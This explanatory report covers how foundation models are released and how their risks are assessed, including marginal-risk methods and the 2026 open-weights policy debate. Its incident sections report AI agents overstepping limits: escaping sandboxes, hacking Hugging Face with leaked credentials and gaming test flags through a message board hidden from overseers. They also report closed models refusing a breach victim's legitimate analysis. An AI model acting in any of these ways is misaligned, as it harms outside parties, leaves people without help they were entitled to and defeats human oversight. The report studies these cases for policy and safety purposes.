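# Risk Mitigation for Open and Closed Foundation Models

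## Foundation models and the ways they are released

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT; others generate images or predict the shapes of proteins. After training a model, the developer decides who else may use it and how. Some companies keep their models in-house, many sell access over the internet, and some let anyone download them. Debates about "open" and "closed" AI are usually about this decision.

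Choosing how to release a model is also a decision about risk, because a model that helps a student write a letter can help a criminal write a fraudulent one. Risk mitigation means finding out what harm a model could do and making that harm less frequent or less severe. The measures that do this are called safeguards. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and account bans. When a model leaves its developer's computers, only the safeguards trained into it are sure to go with it.

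### Weights, running and fine-tuning

Today's foundation models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm runs through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months.

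Training a foundation model produces a set of files. Anyone who has them can run and change the model without repeating the training, so someone who downloads them gets the product of the most expensive step for the price of storage.

Running a model means feeding it an input and computing the output. Customers of an online service need no special hardware, because the provider's computers do the work. Someone running the model alone needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights, which is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes, commonly two bytes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 28 billion weights, according to the *Models* catalogue on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, so it needs about 56 gigabytes, more than a gaming graphics card holds. Compressing each weight to half a byte lowers the model's quality somewhat but reduces this to about 14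 gigabytes, which a good home computer can manage. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion weights, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Even with the same compression it takes 500 gigabytes, so its user has to buy or rent a server with several data-centre chips.

Models that run on smaller hardware are less capable. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best models for each class of hardware on a general index of AI ability. The best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. Most downloads are of far smaller models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion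 account for 1%, according to figures that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing than the original training, but more memory than running the model, because the training software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. A common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, which makes it possible to fine-tune mid-sized models on one or two chips. Fine-tuning takes some skill, but not an unusual amount. When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models, 18% named the difficulty of fine-tuning or customising, while 27% named the cost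 of computing. Many users never fine-tune a model themselves because someone else has already done it. The Hugging Face catalogue, which had more than three million models in October 2026, includes many modified copies of popular models, some of which their uploaders advertise as "uncensored".

### From in-house use to full publication

Between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it there are several steps, and developers currently use all of them.

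At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had in mid-2026 and built to work alone for very long periods. The model had by then disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A developer can also give access to a few chosen outsiders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with its Mythos model, through a programme named Project Glasswing, because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a public release.

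A public chat service, such as ChatGPT, opens the model to everyone, but only through the company's own website or app. Bengio and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a system rather than a model, because OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Users do not interact with the models directly.

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the model automatically, so that other companies can build products on it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, announced two models sold through an API. The weights stay on the provider's computers, but a customer who collects enough of the model's outputs can use them to train another model, a practice known as distillation.

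Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the provider runs the extra training and keeps the resulting weights. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as their example. This option doesn't fit neatly into either the open or the closed category. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes it as more restrictive and more expensive than working on the weights directly, but also notes that customers can use it to weaken a closed model's safety training.

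Another way to release a model is to make its weights downloadable. Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face in October 2026, after three weeks of extra training that, Stanciuc reports, raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Cloud companies also run open models for paying customers, who use them through an API much as they would a closed model, but nobody has to go through such a company to use an open model.

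In the most open releases, the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. A Swiss public consortium did this with its national model, Apertus, which it trained on public supercomputers. Mozilla cites Apertus as a case where the public received the weights, data and training code.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Software is open source if its licence lets anyone read, change and share the code its programmers wrote, for any purpose. News reports often apply the term to any downloadable model, but it fits model weights poorly because they are produced by a training process that the developer may keep private.

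The Open Source Initiative, which reviewed the field in *ATO 2026* (2026), maintains the standard definition of open source software. In October 2024 the nonprofit added a definition for AI, under which users must be free to use, study, modify and share a system. Releasing the weights alone does not meet this definition. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the training code or saved copies from partway through training, outsiders cannot replicate the model's development, which makes it harder to trace the source of a bias. Few developers release that much. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the account of the training data that the definition requires.

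Models whose weights anyone can download can still have different licences. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of such models, lists two large ones released on 4 September 2026. K2-Horizon has a standard open source licence, while GLM-5.3 has one that its developer wrote for it. Even an approved licence settles only the terms of use. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an approved licence, but the Open Source Initiative cautions in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that this does not make them open source AI.

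The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that the Initiative's definition is too weak because it lets developers keep some training data secret. He argues that the training data is the source code of a neural network. Some programmers disagree. They argue that a person who wants to change a finished model fine-tunes its weights and would hardly ever train a new one from scratch, so the weights plus some code are what source code is to ordinary software. Both have a point, because Schneier wants to know how a model came to be as it is, while the programmers want to be able to alter it.

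In 2026 the G7 countries proposed a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no answer. RedMonk, an analyst firm, summarised it in *The G7 on Open Source vs. Open Weights*. The scale has four tiers, based on the weights, the code for running the model, the training code, the training data and any restrictions on use:

- "Open source AI with open data" means that everything is available under an open source licence.
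- "Open source AI" requires the full training code but not necessarily the data.
- "Open weights AI" covers weights and code under an open source licence, and nothing more.
- "Weights available AI" is the same with a restrictive licence.

In all four tiers anyone can download the weights, which is what matters most for judging risk. A person who wants to misuse a model needs the weights. The training data would be of little use to them, and a licence that forbids misuse is, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, hard to enforce and easy for a malicious actor to ignore. Zhang also treats the release of the weights as the critical boundary. Until then, a developer can update its filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Afterwards it can do none of this to the copies other people hold, and it cannot recall them. This report therefore uses "open-weight model", or "open model"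 for short, to mean one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whatever else the developer publishes. It calls every other model closed.

This division is a simplification, and Zhang and Kapoor et al. both call their own versions of it reductive. It groups a model that never leaves the laboratory with one that millions of people use every day. It also doesn't account for how well a closed developer uses its control, or for weights that leak. But it does identify releasing the weights as the one step a developer cannot reverse.

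### Misuse, accidents and models that act against intent

Harm from a model can come about in three ways, and the choice of release affects them differently.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as running a scam or making sexual images of someone without their consent. How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much the model improves on the tools the person already has. Publishing a model's weights affects misuse more directly than it affects other risks. The provider of a closed model can refuse harmful requests, notice patterns of misuse and ban accounts. Someone who has the weights faces only the safeguards inside the model, and can remove them by modifying it. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort this takes. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the desire to try, but worry about the few who are highly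 motivated.

Foundation models can cause harm by accident, as when someone relies on a false statement from a model or on code it wrote that contains a security hole. The provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once. The developer of an open model can release a new version but cannot make anyone install it, and products that other companies have built on the old version also have the fault. However, many more people can examine an open model, which makes it more likely that someone will find the fault.

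A model can also act against its developer's or user's intentions without anyone misusing it. In a 2026 test, staff told OpenAI's in-house model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model instead followed the instructions that came with the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The conflicting instructions could explain why the model chose GitHub, but it also had to get around its sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to block such access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results publicly.

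No outsider had access to that model, so keeping it closed did not prevent the incident. But because OpenAI controlled the model, it could pause it, build monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions rather than single steps, and then restore limited access. OpenAI reports that the new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. Everyone who runs an open model would have to set up something similar. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

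### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Before AI developers began to treat release as a safety question, they normally published a model along with the paper about it. OpenAI broke with that custom in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a version with 124 million. The company said it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing.

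OpenAI then released the model in stages, widening access in steps with checks in between. A version with 355 million weights followed in May and one with 774 million in August, while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and whether software could detect it. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt and an obstacle to research. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University had also published their own replication of the full model, which showed that withholding a model might delay others only briefly.

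The fears about GPT-2 now look exaggerated, and the model is tiny by today's standards. Even so, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, and developers now routinely test a model for dangerous abilities before deciding how to release it.

Anyone judging a foundation model faces two questions. The first is whether every model needs some risk mitigation, including small models and those that never leave the company. The second is how the choice of release affects both marginal risk (the risk the release adds to what would exist anyway) and the safeguards that still work afterwards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) addresses the second question, cautioning against assuming that a closed release is intrinsically safer without examining how good its defences are.

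## Deciding whether a model needs mitigation at all

The claim that every foundation model needs some risk mitigation rests on a short argument:

- The harm a model causes depends on what it can do and how people use it.
- A model has its abilities by the end of training, and its developer's staff usually start using it before anyone outside can.
- So no form of release, open or closed, is enough to exempt a model from mitigation.

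*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) reported that the conflict between the "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding. The statement came from experts with a wide range of views, including the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, whom the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, had brought together. It argued that open and closed models both need risk mitigation, and that small models built to do harm are a neglected problem.

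Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, reached a similar view after a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the workshop report by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, describes closed models as "not immune to misuse or reckless use". Customers can still prompt them to do harmful things, though the provider may be able to respond faster because it has more direct control.

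Agreement among experts doesn't show that the argument is sound, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

### Harm depends on more than the model

Most people would agree that harm depends on both a model's abilities and its use, which gives the model itself a smaller role than it has in most debates about release. *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, argues that assessing safety properly also requires examining where a model runs, what safeguards surround it and who oversees it. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* likewise holds that all of these together shape the risk, "not the weights in isolation".

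The same model can pose different risks depending on what it is connected to. If a court clerk uses a language model to summarise documents on a computer with no internet connection, the worst likely outcome is a bad summary. But if a company connects that model to its email and bank account, a fraudster who sends the right email might get the model to make a payment. A test of the model alone would miss this difference, because the weights are identical.

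Safeguards can therefore sit outside the model, and parties other than its developer can provide some of them. Srikumar and colleagues list fifteen measures and consider which suit the developer, the people who adapt the model, the sites that host it and the companies that build products with it. For example, a developer can screen harmful material out of the training data, while a hosting site can remove versions that someone has tailored for abuse. The universal claim is easier to defend in this form because it only requires someone to act. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that when the work is shared, everyone may leave it to someone else.

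Misuse is also distinct from reckless use. A company that connects a model to its bank account without thinking about fraud is being reckless, and clear instructions from the developer might prevent the harm. Instructions will not stop a fraudster, so preventing deliberate misuse may need policies that have little to do with the model, such as biosecurity rules or teaching people to recognise disinformation.

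The wider system matters for open models too, but their developers don't know what it will be. The provider of a closed model can see roughly what its customers have built and forbid some of it, whereas a developer who publishes the weights has to consider the most dangerous system a user could plausibly build with them.

### Risk before and without publication

Evidence that closed models cause harm is easy to find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for hacking, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and other purposes. Anthropic has not published the weights of any of these models. It selected the most notable cases, so the report shows that people misuse closed models but not how often.

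These models had outside users, however. Someone could accept that selling access to a model creates risk and still believe that a model is safe while it stays inside the company. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested this belief.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. They worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves using software tools. Each agent ran in a sandbox, and many had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally given them some tasks that required files only available online.

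On 12 May, an agent that needed one of these files asked other agents for it by leaving a note in Artifactory, an internal service from which agents could fetch software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a security flaw in the service to reach the internet.

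OpenAI had several chances to notice what was going on. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. OpenAI removed the agents' access, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, when the managers responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

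ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from hacking. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that for 198 of the 898 tasks, none of its models had ever given a correct answer. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

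On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks set up a new message board, and agents found another way to reach the internet. Two days later, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and shared them with the rest. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on dozens of its servers. They gained administrator access to a group of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories.

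Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

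Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they wrongly concluded that OpenAI's version of the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scoring worked and how to fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to copy. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and no person told them to attack anyone.

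In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment, and many joined it anyway. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky but still served the goal of finding a solution.

Most of the activity came from a model with no outside users, no published weights and no planned release. Greenblatt estimated that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. So a model kept inside a company can still be unsafe, even for people who have never dealt with that company.

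The incident is weaker evidence about closed models that have their usual safeguards. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may be right, but outsiders have not confirmed it, because the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined and could redact non-public information, although it did not pay them.

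OpenAI's control over the model helped afterwards, because the company could lock away the weights, but this came late. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm that uncovered the attack.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a mistake in setting up an outside partner's test environment, which accidentally gave the models internet access. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses on its public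 products. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The company then decided to use AI again to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

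Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models through their commercial APIs. This involved sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The company finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company, which would have been a good reason to use an open model even if the closed ones had accepted the requests.

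The disclosure did not name the closed models. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had "refused a large part of that work".

In response, Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It added that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further in an interview with Fortune (2026). He argued that closed models are dangerous to depend on during an attack because they may refuse to examine malicious code, or the provider may flag the user's account. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits when people prefer them, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and fits how such filters work.

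When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not yet know the source. It suspected either a jailbroken closed model or an open model without safeguards. The main attacker turned out to be an internal model that its developer was testing with reduced safeguards.

### When a risk justifies a measure

Filters that stop criminals from getting help with hacking also blocked requests from a victim who was investigating a crime. Every model carries some risk, but that doesn't mean every model needs mitigation. A measure is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks.

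In simple terms, a measure is worth taking if

r × p × H > C

where p is the chance that the model contributes to some harm in a given year, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of the expected harm that the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's yearly cost, including the value of any legitimate uses it blocks.

Suppose a filter costs $50,000 a year and prevents half of a model's expected harm. If the model has a one in a thousand chance each year of contributing to $1 million of damage, its expected harm is $1,000 a year. The filter would prevent $500 of that, so it isn't worth the cost. If another model has a one in a hundred chance each year of contributing to $1 billion of damage, the same filter would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, far more than it costs.

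These figures are invented. Real ones are hard to get because nobody has good estimates of p for disasters that have never happened. Every term can also differ between open and closed models. For example, a filter prevents less harm if users can remove it. The developer usually bears C, while other people suffer most of H. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage to a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A developer that considers only the effects on itself will therefore do too little to mitigate risk.

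The universal claim fails this test if it is read strictly, to mean that every model must have safeguards such as filters or trained refusals. A small model that corrects spelling can do so little harm that the drawbacks of almost any safeguard would outweigh its benefits.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because nobody can know that a model is harmless without considering what it can do, and that assessment is already part of risk mitigation. For the spelling model, this might take a few minutes and lead to no further action. For a model that can find unknown flaws in software, it would take much longer, and OpenAI's experience suggests that the developer needs strong safeguards in place before testing begins.

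Even a one-hour check of each of the three million or so models on Hugging Face would take about 1,500 years of full-time work. Many of these models are modified copies of others, so it would make sense to rely on the check of the original unless the changes affect the copy's risk.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

A public argument about these questions began in the same month as the attack, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models at a much lower cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of copying American research.

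On 24 July, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging the government not to restrict open models. It had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed later than the first companies. Anthropic did not sign, which led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business.

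Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because those who want to cause harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

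The two sides agree on more than the accusations suggest. The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei gives nearly the same reasons for thinking open models may be riskier than closed ones. The signatories also argue that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", because such models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Amodei doesn't say this, but he wants closed models to go through the same compulsory tests as open ones, which suggests he doesn't think closing a model is enough to make it safe.

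The signatories and Amodei disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. They add that if many people can examine a model, more of its weaknesses will be found and fixed. Amodei considers it at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well.

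Each side argues from the field that best supports its case. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it, sometimes within hours. An open model helped the victim in Hugging Face's investigation, but that is only one case, and providers of closed models could have avoided part of the problem by giving verified investigators less restricted access. In biology, a model can speed up vaccine design, but factories still have to make the vaccine and clinics have to give it to people. Amodei's warning is therefore more convincing for biology than as a general rule, although it describes what future models may be able to do rather than anything that has happened.

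Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show whether a model is able to help with a dangerous task, but not how many attackers will use it or how quickly hospitals and companies will protect themselves.

Amodei and the letter also disagree about who has to act, and when. Amodei wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Amodei writes that these tests would have to be global and include China to work. The letter also supports evaluations and attempts to break models' defences, but does not call for a law requiring them. It calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warns against "premature restrictions".

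Waiting for demonstrated harm is more reasonable for closed models than for open ones, because nobody can recall an open model once the harm appears. The signatories' principle is therefore hardest to defend for open models, which they want to protect, at least where the possible harm is severe.

But tests before release would not be enough either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of test. A law that applied only to models intended for release would also not have covered the main model involved, because OpenAI never planned to release it. To cover such cases, the law would have to require testing once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and set rules for containing the model during the tests.

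### Small developers and small harmful models

One objection to duties that apply to every model is that they would fall hardest on the developers least able to afford them. If a full set of safety tests costs $200,000, that is 0.1% of the budget for a company that has spent $200 million on a leading model, but it could exceed the entire project budget of a university research group. If small developers gave up, the large companies would face less competition.

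Their customers would lose as well. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out in a policy brief that small businesses can choose among many open models, which are often cheaper than closed ones. The signatories of the July letter make a similar point about startups, universities and public institutions. An assessment of any measure that would reduce the number of open models should count the loss of these benefits against it.

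The usual approach is to make duties depend on how capable a model is. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, and names those from startups and academia as examples. This is proportionate because the models that could do the most harm would get the most scrutiny, and most small developers would have no duties. It matters that the exemption depends on the model rather than the developer, because a startup with forty employees can fine-tune one of the most capable open models, and the result may be as dangerous as anything from a large company.

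Someone then has to decide what counts as capable. Laws that draw such a line often use the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure. Scores on general tests of ability are another option. Both measures miss the models that worried Bateman and colleagues. An image generator fine-tuned to make sexual pictures of real people needs little computing and would do badly on a general test, but it is very good at making those pictures. The same problem could arise with models that specialise in biology. Srikumar and colleagues note that some of the most advanced models are narrow, such as those trained on biological sequences.

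A rule based on size would also exempt the very small models that make up most downloads from Hugging Face. Nearly all of them are probably harmless, but the rule would exempt the harmful ones too.

One way to close the gap is to check, in addition to a model's general capability, whether someone built or modified it for a harmful purpose or trained it on data from a dangerous field. The developer of an ordinary small model could answer this in a minute. People who build models to do harm would lie or not answer, so others would have to check their models. Hosting sites are well placed to do this because they can see how uploaders describe their models and which models users report. Srikumar and colleagues recommend that these sites set clear rules for the models they host and enforce them consistently. They also suggest that the people who adapt models may deserve closer attention from policymakers,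 since their changes can introduce risks the original did not have.

Hosting sites can only remove models that people upload to them, but the makers of a harmful model can train it on their own computers and share it in private chat groups. Mitigation then has to focus on the harm itself, for example through police investigations, help for victims and the removal of harmful content from social media.

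## Estimating what a release adds to existing risk

A model can contribute to a crime that would have happened without it. A fraudster who gets a convincing letter from one model might otherwise have used another, or written the letter himself. In that case, withholding the first model would not have prevented the fraud, and counting the victim's whole loss as a risk of release would overstate the benefit of keeping the model closed.

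For this reason researchers distinguish absolute risk, which is the total, from marginal risk, which is the difference one release makes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The situation "without it" is the baseline, and many disputes about open models are about what that baseline should include. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) named two possible baselines, closed models and older technology such as search engines, and called the evidence of added risk "quite limited" in both cases. Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure, and a US government report took it up later in 2024.

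Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Giving two models the same test is much simpler than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

A release can reduce overall risk if it helps defenders more than attackers. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that very capable open models would reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because people outside AI companies could do safety research on them and the public would become more aware of the danger.

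### The six steps, applied to finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues worked through their procedure for a threat that has since become much more serious, the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically. This is how they saw it in February 2024:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and what they would do. Here they range from lone hackers to states, and they would use a model to search software for flaws to exploit.
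2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to guard against all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their defences so that a single flaw doesn't expose everything, search their own software with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
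4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, since a provider cannot easily tell an attacker's request from a security researcher's.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can use language models too, for example to make fuzzers cover more code, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
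6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their lead in access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop and needed no skill to use once somebody had shared a fine-tuned version. There were already documented victims, and defences were weak.

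Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped some of the steps. They stressed that these gaps made the studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not make them wrong.

The first step is to define the attacker, and even this is difficult. Zhang found that developers often describe the attacker vaguely or inconsistently. The paper suggests specifying six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that explains basic laboratory technique could greatly help a novice with a year to spare but be no use to a state laboratory. An estimate that doesn't specify the attacker is therefore hard to interpret.

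The procedure also has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse, not accidents or unforeseen dangers. It provides no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of a release, so a low marginal risk supports publishing a model but doesn't settle whether to publish it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, and let one unit of help be what one attacker gains from the strongest available model. All figures in this example are invented.

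At first the strongest model is closed. Its safeguards stop 900 of 1,000 attackers, but the other 100 still get help from it, worth one unit each. Of the 900, 60% (540 people) turn to a weaker model that anyone can download. Its help is worth 40% as much to each of them, or 216 units in total. The baseline is 100 + 216 = 316 units.

Now a developer publishes the weights of an equally strong model, and 70% of the attackers can run it. They get 700 units. Of the remaining 300 attackers, 10% still get help from the closed model (30 units), and 60% of the rest still use the weaker one (about 65 units). The new total is 700 + 30 + 65 = 795, so the release adds 479 units.

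Someone who ignored the baseline would have blamed the release for all 795. Someone who argued that attackers "already have AI" would have put its contribution near zero. Both would be far off, and how far depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Help before the release | Help after | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 316 | 795 | 479 |
| 50% of attackers, not 10%, get help from the closed model | 620 | 886 | 266 |
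| The weaker free model is worth 90% as much, not 40% | 586 | 876 | 290 |
| Only 5% of attackers, not 70%, can run the new model | 316 | 350 | 34 |

In the second row, the closed model's safeguards often fail, so publishing a similar model adds less risk. In the last row, the new model is so large that few attackers have the hardware to run it.

The 70% in the main example can include people who could not remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these people can download a copy that a professional team has already modified.

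To turn units of help into an estimate of added risk, an assessor would also need to know how many attackers try, how often they succeed with and without help, and how much damage they do. The 479 units could lead to many additional thefts, or to none if the attackers all fail at a step the model cannot help with.

### How total risk can rise while each release looks harmless

A month later, a second developer publishes an equally strong model that the same 700 attackers can run. They already have one, so the total stays at 795 and the second release adds nothing relative to current risk.

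The second developer's claim is correct, but the first could have made it too if it had known that a rival was about to publish, since the attackers would soon have had a strong model anyway. Each developer would have a good argument that its own release made no difference, although together they added 479 units. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can point out that the worker would have fallen ill regardless. In some countries the courts would hold all the owners liable.

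Total risk can also rise in small steps. If developers raised the weaker free model's value from 40% to 100% of the strongest model's in six equal releases, each release would add 10 percentage points for the same 540 users, or 54 units. A rule against any release that adds more than 60 units would allow all six, and the total would rise from the original baseline of 316 units to 640. A single release that made the same improvement would add 324 units and break the rule.

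*Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes this objection strongly. It argues that a developer can shrink its marginal risk by "taking smaller steps" at the same overall pace, and that the number of developers multiplies the effect. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. A reader replied that the post overestimated the marginal risk of one more developer, and gave a case in which three developers are each 80% likely to build a system able to kill everyone, and such a system has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The overall chance of disaster is then 89%, compared with 86% if there were only two developers. The example also shows that marginal risk can be small when total risk is high.

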